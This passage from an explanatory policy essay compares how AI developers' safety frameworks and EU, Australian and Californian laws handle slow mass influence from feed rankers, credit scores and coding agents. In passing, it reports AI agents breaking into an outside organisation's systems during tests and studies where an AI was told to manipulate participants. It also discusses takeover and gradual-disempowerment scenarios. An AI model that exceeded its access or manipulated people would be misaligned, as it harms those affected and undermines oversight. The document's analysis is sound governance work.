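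Under this wording, however, an outcome also counts as new if nobody could previously have achieved it at that scale or for that cost. A campaign that wanted a 14-minute conversation with each of 50 million voters in 2021 would have needed nearly 12 million hours of canvassers' time. A chatbot could hold those conversations for far less money, so mass persuasion by chatbot might pass the test even though an ordinary feed does not.

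The last test is hard to apply to a change in opinion over several months. Such a change isn't instantaneous, so it meets the test only if it is irremediable. A company can change its ranking algorithm overnight, which suggests that a remedy exists. But in the 2023 trial on X, switching the algorithm off did not measurably reverse its effect, though another remedy might.

The test also does not exclude a process just because it is slow. OpenAI tracks AI that speeds up AI research, which is a process rather than a single event, partly because the result could be irremediable. It could track a gradual political change on the same grounds if it expected the change to become permanent. But early on, when a company could still prepare, people will disagree about whether the change is heading toward permanence.

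### Where persuasion went

OpenAI's first framework included persuasion, but since April 2025 the company has handled it outside the framework. It now relies on the Model Spec (OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). OpenAI explained that many persuasion problems need solutions from society as a whole, and that the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. It also left persuasion off its list of research categories, which covers dangers that fail the framework's five tests but could still contribute to severe harm.

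In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found OpenAI's argument for removing persuasion unconvincing. In thezvi's view, a company can still be responsible for a problem that needs a response from society. When asked to evaluate the argument, OpenAI's own o3 model recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category.

Restoring the old category would have done little about feeds, though, because its threshold measured how strongly a model could persuade each person, not how many people it reached. Its "Critical" level described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. The ranking in the earlier example, which moved 100,000 of 50 million votes, would have been far below that level.

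OpenAI now plans to change its safety framework again. Most of the framework dates from December 2023, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The plans in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cover monitoring, alignment and security during training and use, but don't mention persuasion. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI still judged its new model by the existing thresholds and linked to the 2025 version of the framework.

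### Manipulation returns through regulation

New requirements in California and the EU have led OpenAI to list manipulation as a risk again, in a different document. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit those requirements, and said the older framework remained the foundation. The new framework names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks and gives influence operations and election interference as examples.

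For the other three risks, OpenAI set out three tiers of ability with examples of each. It has no tiers for manipulation and calls its approach exploratory. It thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand.

That preference suits slow influence, since a laboratory test cannot show what happens when hundreds of millions of people use a product for a year. But OpenAI's examples are all deliberate campaigns. Staff who look for propagandists among their users would not notice if ordinary use slightly changed everyone's opinions, because they would need a comparison group to detect that.

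The two OpenAI documents also set different thresholds for harm. The newer one includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses "arising from a single incident". These numbers are far lower than the older framework's, but the single-incident limit excludes harm that builds up gradually. The shopping recommender in the earlier example would cost people thirty times the dollar threshold each year without causing an incident. OpenAI says its definition "includes" single-incident risks, so the list may not be complete, but nothing on it resembles a slow loss spread over many people.

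The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* includes a safety chapter drafted by independent experts under chairs including Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025). In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs and vice-chairs describe the code as a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, and say that the obligations behind this chapter apply to providers of the most advanced models. The code would not apply to a recommender that can only rank posts, because such a system is not a general-purpose model.

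According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a company that follows the chapter must always assess four risks, including manipulation. It is also expected to look for other systemic risks, such as risks to fundamental rights. A chatbot that slowly changed what a country believed could therefore come under the code either as manipulation or as another systemic risk. But the European Partnership for Democracy (2025) objects that the code's annex mentions risks to democracy only under harmful manipulation, and too vaguely to cover threats to elections and civic participation. Because the code refers to risks to society only in broad terms, a company has a lot of freedom to decide which slow effects to investigate.

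### Google, Anthropic and a company's own products

Google builds frontier models and also runs YouTube and the world's most-used search engine, so its framework is a better test of how a company treats its own rankings. The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, has a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, over the course of its interactions with people, enough to cause additional severe harm.

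YouTube's recommendations could change beliefs and still fall outside this threshold, for three reasons. The framework covers models with general abilities close to or beyond those of Google's other models, and a specialised ranker lacks them. Google measures the added harm against a world without generative AI, which already had ordinary feeds. It also defines misuse as "threat actors" using a model to cause harm, and most people would not apply that term to a product team that raises the weight on viewing time.

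Suppose Google used Gemini, its frontier model, to rank YouTube videos. Google's safety framework would cover the model, but the ranking would still be meant to serve viewers and sell advertising. Google does consider misuse by its own employees, and concludes that background checks, access restrictions and similar controls are enough. Those controls can stop an engineer acting without permission, but not a ranking change that managers have approved.

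Google's framework excludes recommendation systems, so a ranking change won't trigger the formal review that a frontier model gets when it reaches a dangerous level of capability. Google has other responsibility practices for risks outside this framework, and people at the company may still examine recommendations.

Google expects harm from manipulation to unfold at "lower velocity" than harm from other threats, and thinks society can defend itself, so it advises against protecting models from theft in ways that would greatly hold back innovation. It still recommends the same security level for manipulation as for weapons and cyberattacks, but it has a lower tier for weapons risks that are significant without being severe, and no such tier for manipulation.

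Under its framework, Google considers how widely it will release a model only once the model has reached a dangerous level of ability, when judging the risk that remains. A less persuasive system would never get to that stage, even with an enormous audience.

At the same stage, Google considers whether other companies' models have similar abilities and weaker safeguards, in which case its own release may add little risk. This reasoning works well for dangerous instructions, because a second copy changes little once they are public, but less well for influence over users' opinions. If five companies each run a feed that changes the opinions of 1 per cent of its own 100 million users, each company changes the opinions of a million people, whatever the other four do.

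Google's tests also focus on conversation. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports nine studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. In some conditions, the researchers told the AI to manipulate participants, then tested whether it could affect their choices in simulated investments or their preferences among dietary supplements. The AI was least effective on health topics, and success in one area did not predict success in another.

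That finding is a reason not to multiply one average effect across every subject people discuss with a chatbot. The method would also work for studying feeds, since the researchers assigned people at random, included a comparison group without AI, and measured attitudes before and after. But a feed might take weeks to have an effect, and detecting it might require many more participants.

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has no social media feeds of its own. The main chapters of version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, cover procedures: a roadmap of safety goals, risk reports, outside review and governance. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of an earlier version by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic committed to publish a risk report every three to six months. The roadmap's goals are public but are not hard commitments. In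 April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, the power to request outside review of the risk reports.

Regular reports could track a slow change better than a single test before release. They would show aggregate influence only if Anthropic compared outcomes for people who used Claude with those for similar people who did not.

### The case for putting dangerous abilities first

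This focus makes sense because a company can test whether a model finds security flaws, and staff know what to do when the result is clear. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. Slow influence has no equally obvious point at which a company should stop.

Staff can also act quickly on an agent's behaviour. When OpenAI's monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, teams have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm and are supposed to pause the activity if they can't. This rule would be useless for a feed, because the X trial took seven weeks to measure one shift in opinion.

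Another reason is that a company may get no second chance after a model helps someone start an epidemic, whereas a country can often correct a bad ranking formula before the damage becomes severe. There is also direct evidence of danger from agents. In 2026, as OpenAI acknowledged, AI agents broke into an outside organisation's systems during tests. By contrast, the field experiments on feeds found shifts of a few points in political views, several null results, and no mass radicalisation.

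Safety work also takes money and computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. If the same small team had to oversee weapons, cyberattacks, political opinion and teenagers' sleep, it might handle all of them badly. A separate team with its own experts seems better for the last two.

The argument for separate teams depends on those teams having real power. OpenAI's framework gives an internal safety group a formal role in deciding whether safeguards are adequate before a release. OpenAI now covers persuasion through policies on what models and customers may do, but the framework sets no level of measured influence at which the company would delay a product.

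A company could set a threshold for slow, widespread influence. For example, it might keep a random group of users on an unpersonalised feed and agree to reverse any ranking change that moved political views by more than 0.2 percentage points. The largest platforms have enough users to detect a shift that small. The threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, as is a threshold of $1 billion. A more serious weakness is that the company would detect the shift only after exposing millions of people to it, so the threshold would limit harm rather than prevent it. Legislators can also set duties for platforms, regardless of what developers' own frameworks leave out.

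### Harm without misuse or malfunction

Three accounts of AI risk start from the possibility that harm can occur even when every system works and nobody intends it. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a 2019 article, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that people too often divide AI dangers into misuse and accidents. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, when a person misuses a system or the system fails. A structural risk comes from how technology changes people's incentives.

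Their examples include nuclear deterrence. If AI gets good enough at interpreting sensor data, one country might be able to find another's hidden missiles. The second country would then have to worry about losing them in a surprise attack, which would give it a reason to launch early in a crisis. This makes war more likely even if the AI works perfectly and neither government wants to fight.

Facebook's 2018 ranking change is a much smaller case with a similar structure. Several political parties said the change had pushed them towards negative campaigning, and if one party had refused, its rivals would still have had the same incentive. Today's ranking systems therefore illustrate at least the first steps, which are a new reward and competitors who say they respond to it. The further step to a war or a comparable disaster concerns other uses of AI.

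The main objection to the structural account is that it is too broad. People's incentives contribute to nearly every harm, so the label excludes little and gives a company nothing definite to test. Google's framework, for example, mentions structural risks as something that AI able to do AI research could make worse, but has no separate threshold for them.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, one of the researchers behind the simulations of user tampering, gives a more specific account in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. The paper describes two ways AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. One is a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI. The other is an accumulative catastrophe, in which manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption each weaken society and make the others worse. Eventually, a shock that a healthier society would have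 survived causes an irreversible collapse.

Small harms don't always accumulate in this way. Suppose that each year AI adds 1 unit of damage to a country's institutions and people repair 20 per cent of the existing damage. The damage stops growing at 5 units. But if damage also makes repair harder, so that the repair rate falls by one percentage point for each unit of damage, repairs can never remove more than 1 unit a year.

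| Damage added each year | If repair stays at 20% | If damage weakens repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 units | Levels off at 4.5 | Levels off at about 7 |
| 1.1 units | Levels off at 5.5 | Never levels off |

In the second case, about a fifth more harm each year turns a stable problem into one that grows without limit. Kasirzadeh's argument depends on an effect like this, and critics can reasonably ask for evidence that it is happening. Societies also respond to damage by passing laws, founding news outlets and changing their habits, which may make them better at repairing it.

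Current feeds provide some evidence for the early steps, since ranking can make hostile posts more common and change views on particular issues. None of the trials measured whether a country had become worse at recovering from shocks, and a few weeks would be too short to find out. The final collapse is a hypothesis about the future, and it involves many more kinds of AI than the systems that rank feeds.

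*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025), starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Employers need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and publishers need writers and readers. If AI can do more of this work at lower cost, each organisation has a reason to use it, and those that refuse may lose to competitors.

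As institutions need people less, they have less reason to respond to what people want. The effects can also spread, for example if companies that employ few people use their wealth to change the law. People may eventually be unable to regain control, even if no AI sought power and each decision to replace people with AI looked sensible at the time.

Critics answer that people would still have votes and property. If AI systems do what their owners and users ask, people could also use them to spot the trend and organise against it, so humanity would have to miss a long series of chances to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues think formal controls such as voting are weaker than they look, because institutions' practical need for people has always supported these controls. Nobody can test that claim properly while institutions still depend on human workers.

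Ranking systems illustrate one early step in this account, since software now does much of the selecting that editors used to do. They are also a counterexample to the later steps, because a feed earns money from human attention and its owner needs people to keep coming back, even if it doesn't always treat them well. The owner would depend less on people if advertisers began paying to reach AI shopping agents instead of the people those agents shop for.

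## Laws that go by reach or field of use

AI developers' safety frameworks start from what a model can do. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 instead bases an online service's heaviest duties on how many people use it, and its AI Act of 2024 bases most of its heavy duties on what a system is for. Both laws can apply to software that only ranks or scores, because neither requires a system to act alone.

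### The Digital Services Act

The DSA defines a recommender system as a fully or partly automated system that suggests information to a platform's users or sets its order and prominence, including in search results. A company therefore can't avoid the law by having staff pick some of the posts, and the law applies even though users choose what to click.

The strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Once the European Commission has designated such a service, its operator must:

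- assess the service's systemic risks at least once a year, and before releasing a feature likely to have a critical effect on them
- take reasonable and effective steps to reduce those risks, which can include changing the recommender
- pay for an independent audit every year
- offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling

Systemic risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public debate, children and mental health. A small influence on many people's votes could therefore count as a systemic risk.

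Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their interests. A feed without profiling might put the newest posts first, or the most popular ones, as TikTok's version does. Sorting by popularity has its own feedback loop, as the Music Lab experiment showed, so switching off profiling doesn't make a feed neutral.

The 45 million threshold counts users across the EU, so it can miss a service's influence within one country. A network that every Estonian used daily would have about 1.4 million users, or 3 per cent of the threshold. The law also counts each service separately. If one vendor's software ranked posts for thirty apps with 5 million users each, a single mistake could affect up to 150 million people, even though none of the apps would reach the threshold.

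### Findings against TikTok and Meta

The Commission opened its case against TikTok on 19 February 2024, according to *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny*, a summary by the law firm Schjødt. The case covered the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's recommender, age checks, researchers' access to data and other matters.

The European Commission issued the first preliminary findings on addictive design in February 2026. It thought TikTok should change its basic design, for example by phasing out infinite scroll, adding effective breaks and adapting its recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to fight them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The maximum fine is 6 per cent of global turnover, or about $11 billion if TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, took in the $186 billion it reportedly hoped for in 2025.

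In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary conclusion about Facebook and Instagram. NL Times' *Addictive design* (2026) reports that Meta must change key features or risk a fine that could run into billions of euros. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) lists personalised recommendations, infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications among these features. Later that month the Commission objected that TikTok's "For You" feed could recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user, according to *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026) by Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC.

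The finding that deals most directly with ranking came on 6 November 2026. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* raises the concern that the more someone interacts with videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them the feed recommends. The system treats watching and liking such videos as signs of interest, according to the press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026). TikTok disputes this finding too.

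A scoring formula can produce that result without anyone intending it. Mbioh reproduces a simplified TikTok formula that the New York Times published in 2021. It works much like X's. Viewing time adds to the score whether a teenager watches a video about extreme dieting to the end because it upsets her or watches a cookery video because she enjoys it.

The null results from field experiments do not contradict the Commission, because they are averages, which can miss effects on the vulnerable people it is concerned with. The Commission also has to prove something different from what the experiments tested, because the addictive design case rests on TikTok's duties to assess and reduce risks (Verfassungsblog, 2026). It can find a breach if TikTok did either badly, without tracing a particular user's illness to a particular ranking.

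These findings are preliminary, and a company can respond to them before any final decision. The EU fined X €120 million under the DSA in late 2025 over misleading blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not over its ranking. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that the EU accepted X's proposed remedies in July. In January 2026 the Commission had separately widened its investigation of X to include the recommender and its move to a Grok-based system.

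Slow enforcement is a weakness. The Commission took more than two and a half years after opening the TikTok case to reach a preliminary finding on rabbit holes. By Peter Mick's count, X changed one of its ranking weights three times between August and early December 2026. A decision may be out of date before the Commission issues it, unless it covers the company's method for testing changes as well as the current ranking design.

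### What published risk assessments measure

Large platforms must publish their DSA risk assessments, though they can remove confidential material. A company typically lists possible harms, rates how likely and severe each one is, describes its safeguards and then rates the remaining risk. Severity usually depends partly on how many people a harm could affect, so these reports account for reach, unlike most autonomy scales.

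But a rating of "medium" doesn't measure how much a feed has changed anyone. Suppose a platform says that reminders to take a break have reduced the risk to mental health from "high" to "medium". It may know how many reminders people saw and how many dismissed them. To find out whether the feed harms users' sleep or mood, it would have to compare similar people with and without the ranking, and then see whether the reminders narrowed the difference. (In the Chinese experiment described earlier, bedtime reminders increased late-night use.)

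In 2025, the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, a coalition of campaign groups, examined the first published reports. It complained mainly that companies concentrated on harmful user posts, paid too little attention to the design of their own services, and gave too few figures to show whether their safeguards worked. The coalition wants stricter enforcement, but anyone can check its criticism against the reports.

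Audits don't fill the gap, because an auditor can confirm that a company carried out its assessment and kept its promises even if the company measured the wrong thing. The DSA also lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms, but this doesn't let them randomly assign users to different feeds. The law requires companies to assess population effects but doesn't require the randomized experiments that would measure them best.

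### The AI Act's list of fields

The AI Act covers machine-based systems that operate with "varying levels of autonomy" and infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A feed ranker and a credit-scoring model both fit this definition. Autonomy helps determine whether software counts as an AI system, but has little effect on how strict the rules for that system are.

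The strict rules apply to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of products such as machinery or medical devices. Most of the others have a listed use in a field such as education, hiring, credit, essential public services, policing, migration or the courts. Makers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep records and design for human oversight. If a system keeps learning after release, its maker must also limit the risk that biased outputs will feed back into later inputs, as happened with the simulated police patrols.

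A system on the list can still avoid high-risk status if it poses no significant risk and does only one of a few limited jobs, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for someone else's assessment. Software that sorts a loan applicant's documents into folders could qualify. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, so a credit score stays high-risk even if it only helps a loan officer prepare to assess the application, and however carefully the officer reviews it. Under California's rules, careful review by the officer can exempt the score.

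The list classifies AI systems by intended use. It includes AI intended to influence an election or how people vote, so a feed built to increase viewing time would fall outside that entry even if it changed more votes than any campaign tool. Performative power, by contrast, depends on results, regardless of intent.

A system's status under the list also doesn't depend on how many people it affects. A hiring model that screens twelve applicants for one shop has the same status as one that screens four million for 156 employers.

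In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add recommenders to the list if they belonged to social media platforms above the DSA's threshold. This would have been a rare AI rule that combined reach with field of use, but negotiators left it out of the final act. The best argument for leaving it out is that the DSA already required the same platforms to assess their recommenders. The proposal would mainly have added duties on training data, technical records and human oversight. Nobody could check billions of placements a day by hand, so human oversight of a feed would have had to mean supervising its weights and its overall effects.

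The AI Act also bans certain manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. The ban is not limited to listed fields, so it could cover a feed in an extreme case, but a regulator would have trouble applying it to ordinary engagement ranking.

Credit and hiring systems do not have to meet the high-risk rules yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the deadline for listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028.

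### Australia lets users choose the default

Australia's Parliament passed its Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026. The Act includes a plan to let people choose which feed opens when they start an app. The government said in *My feed, My Way* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026) that platforms would have to notify new and existing users and offer them a choice between personalised recommendations and the friends and creators they follow.

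GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) points out that the second option specifies which accounts supply the posts but not their order, although news reports often described it as chronological. A platform might still rank those posts by predicted replies, so a "following" feed might keep some of the problem the law is meant to solve.

The details depend on rules that the communications minister has yet to make, and the wider duty has a 12-month transition. Definitions will need care. Under the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), a September draft that Parliament later amended, a service has a "recommender feature" if it can select material using any information associated with a user's account. A list of followed accounts is such information, so the definition, read literally,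 covers even a plain chronological feed.

Letting users choose their default feed is a stronger measure than offering an alternative in a hidden setting. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to make it easier to find the option of a feed that doesn't use profiling, and to stop Facebook and Instagram from switching people back when they reopened the app. The Australian plan would require a lasting choice from the start.

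Letting people switch off personalised recommendations may not change much, though. In Scimex's *Proposed 'My feed, my way' laws*, a collection of expert comments, the media researcher Lisa Harrison cites a 2025 survey of 6,217 people in six countries, in which only one in five said they would do so. She adds that Europeans who try the alternative tend to go back. Americans seem keener on it. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that 46 per cent prefer chronological feeds and 26 per cent algorithmic ones, but that the heaviest users prefer algorithmic feeds by 44 per cent to 38.

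Heavy users matter because they account for so much of the viewing. If a fifth of users opt out but spend only 20 minutes a day on the app, while everyone else spends an hour, only about 8 per cent of viewing time moves to the new feed. The option may also affect new users more than existing ones, who may keep following accounts they found through the algorithm, as people did in the X trial.

Platforms have often said that people use a chronological feed less, even when they say they prefer it. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, asks whether less use would be bad. It would hurt advertising revenue, but it would not obviously hurt users.

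The Greens and safety campaigners wanted the unpersonalised feed to be the default for everyone unless they chose otherwise, but Rintoul reports in *Social media laws* that the draft did not include this. People tend to keep default settings, so the change would probably have affected far more people. It would also have taken recommendations away from many who like them until they found the setting.

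The other main objection is about speech. Opposition leader Angus Taylor called the act a "blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if his party wins in 2028, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). The US ambassador argued that vague harms and fines of up to 5 per cent of global revenue would lead platforms to remove lawful posts. This is a serious objection to the act's duties on harmful material, since a company may delete too much for fear of being fined. It applies less to the choice of feed, which removes no posts and lets users decide.

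Australia's wider duty uses reach differently from the DSA. It covers online services of all sizes, though the September draft let the minister exempt those that pose little risk or have few Australian users. *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026) reports that providers will have to write a risk assessment every year. But the duty covers a narrower range of harms than the DSA. An analysis of the draft by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) found little to suggest that the duty would extend to risks to elections or media freedom. A feed that slowly shifted political views might therefore concern European regulators but not Australian ones.

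### California's law on feeds for minors

California went further for children with SB 976, a 2024 law that bars companies from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The term covers feeds that select or order other people's posts using information about the user or their device. A feed of accounts the user has asked to follow is allowed if no other personal information affects the order, so the law covers how posts are ranked as well as which posts are shown. It has no minimum number of users.

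At first the ban applied only when a company knew that a user was a minor. From 1 January 2027, companies must make a reasonable effort to establish that a user is an adult before showing such a feed. Critics object that adults will face age checks too. Parents can also consent to the feed for their children. There is little experimental evidence on the benefits for teenagers, since the main feed trials involved adults.

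The trade group NetChoice sued, arguing that arranging posts is protected speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court had treated a platform's selection of posts under its own content standards as expression, but did not decide whether the same applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. In September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block most of the California law, partly because whether a feed is protected speech depends on how its algorithm works. A company has a stronger free-speech claim when its feed reflects more choices by staff, but it then has more difficulty arguing that it merely gives users what they want.

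*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares the main frontier AI bills before the US Congress in 2026. These bills address advanced models, so probably none of them would cover a specialised feed ranker.

### Five systems and five tests

The table assumes that all five systems are in use in the EU, and that the feed and the search engine each have 100 million users there. Autonomy is scored on Feng and colleagues' scale from 1 to 5, with the task defined as the user's choice. Article 22 of the GDPR is the rule on automated decisions at issue in the SCHUFA case.

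| System | Autonomy level | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act high-risk | DSA's strictest duties | Company safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed ranker | 1 | Probably not | No | Yes | Mostly no |
| Search engine | 1 | Probably not | No | Yes | Only for a frontier model inside it |
| Credit score from an agency | 1 | Yes, if lenders rely on it strongly | Yes, from December 2027 | No | No |
| Rent recommender | 1, or higher if it accepts rents automatically | Probably not | No | No | No |
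| Coding agent with 200 users | 4 or 5 | Not for ordinary coding | Not for ordinary coding | No | Yes, if it runs on a frontier model |

Only the DSA covers the feed and the search engine. If its assessments miss an effect, no other test in the table is likely to catch it, and a feed with 40 million users is exempt from the DSA's strictest duties. Article 22 of the GDPR rarely applies because ranking one post above another seldom has a significant effect on one person.

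Credit scoring has the most legal protection, under two laws. Article 22 of the GDPR gives a rejected borrower rights in their own case, while the AI Act puts duties on the system's maker before anyone applies for a loan. Some of the paperwork will overlap. Neither law's test measures whether several lenders using the same model keep rejecting the same people.

The rent recommender falls outside every test because it prices flats rather than judging people, housing rents are not on the AI Act's list, and landlords can refuse its advice. Competition law can apply, as the American case against RealPage showed, but only if someone can prove unlawful coordination. If landlords gradually raised rents without sharing confidential data, tenants might have no legal grounds for complaint.

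The coding agent is the reverse case. Both its high autonomy and the safety framework concern what it might do without permission, such as deleting a database or breaking into another computer. Either could cause serious damage even if the agent had only one user, so it makes sense that reach plays no part. The AI Act would treat the agent as high-risk if its maker intended it for a listed use, and it puts separate duties on the developer of the underlying general-purpose model.

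### Adding reach, correlation and reversibility

One remedy is to report three more figures alongside the autonomy grade. The ARC framework's "blast radius" score is already a rough measure of reach.

Reach would be the number of people or decisions the system affects each month. Correlation could be Bommasani and colleagues' ratio, which compares the actual number of shared rejections with the number expected if decisions were independent. Reversibility would be the share of an effect that disappears within, say, two months of switching the system off.

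These figures would change which systems get attention. The rent recommender would get more if it advised most large landlords in a city, because one error would affect thousands of tenants at once. A feed would get more because of its reach, and also because its effects would be harder to reverse if they lasted as they seemed to on X. The coding agent would still get close supervision because of its autonomy. A weather app with 500 million users would score high on reach, so reach alone should lead to a review of the app's effects, not heavy regulation.

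Attaching a separate duty to each figure would work better than averaging them. If each figure ran from 1 to 5, with 5 the most worrying, a feed might get 1 for autonomy, 5 for reach, 5 for correlation and 4 for how hard its effects are to undo, an average of 3.75. The coding agent might get 5, 1, 1 and 4, an average of 2.75. A regulator who went by the average would relax supervision of the agent, even though it is the system that most needs someone to approve its actions.

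| High score | Duty it could trigger | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Approval of risky steps | Staff time on each case |
| Reach | A yearly estimate of the average effect | A comparison group without the system |
| Correlation | Review by a different model or by people with their own information | Sharing data between competitors |
| Hard to reverse | Gradual release, with tests of what happens after switching off | Slower improvements |

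Reach is the easiest to measure, since platforms in the EU already publish user numbers. Correlation is harder to measure because it requires matching the same applicants across rival firms. Those firms have good reasons not to share such data, and in the rental market sharing it was itself the problem. A regulator could hold the data instead, but applicants would have to trust it with their records.

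Measuring an effect and its reversal takes a lot of people. As shown earlier, detecting a shift of 0.2 percentage points in an evenly split vote takes about a million people in each group. A platform with 45 million users could withhold its ranking from a million of them, or about 2 per cent. A platform with 5 million users would have to withhold it from a fifth of them, which could badly damage the business. Smaller platforms would have to pool their results or limit themselves to detecting larger effects.

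Any threshold also gives companies a reason to stay just below it, perhaps by splitting one app into two. A regulator could limit this by counting everyone whose results depend on the same model, whatever the app is called. That would also cover a vendor with thirty small apps. But the regulator would need to know which companies use the same model, and many of them treat that as a trade secret.
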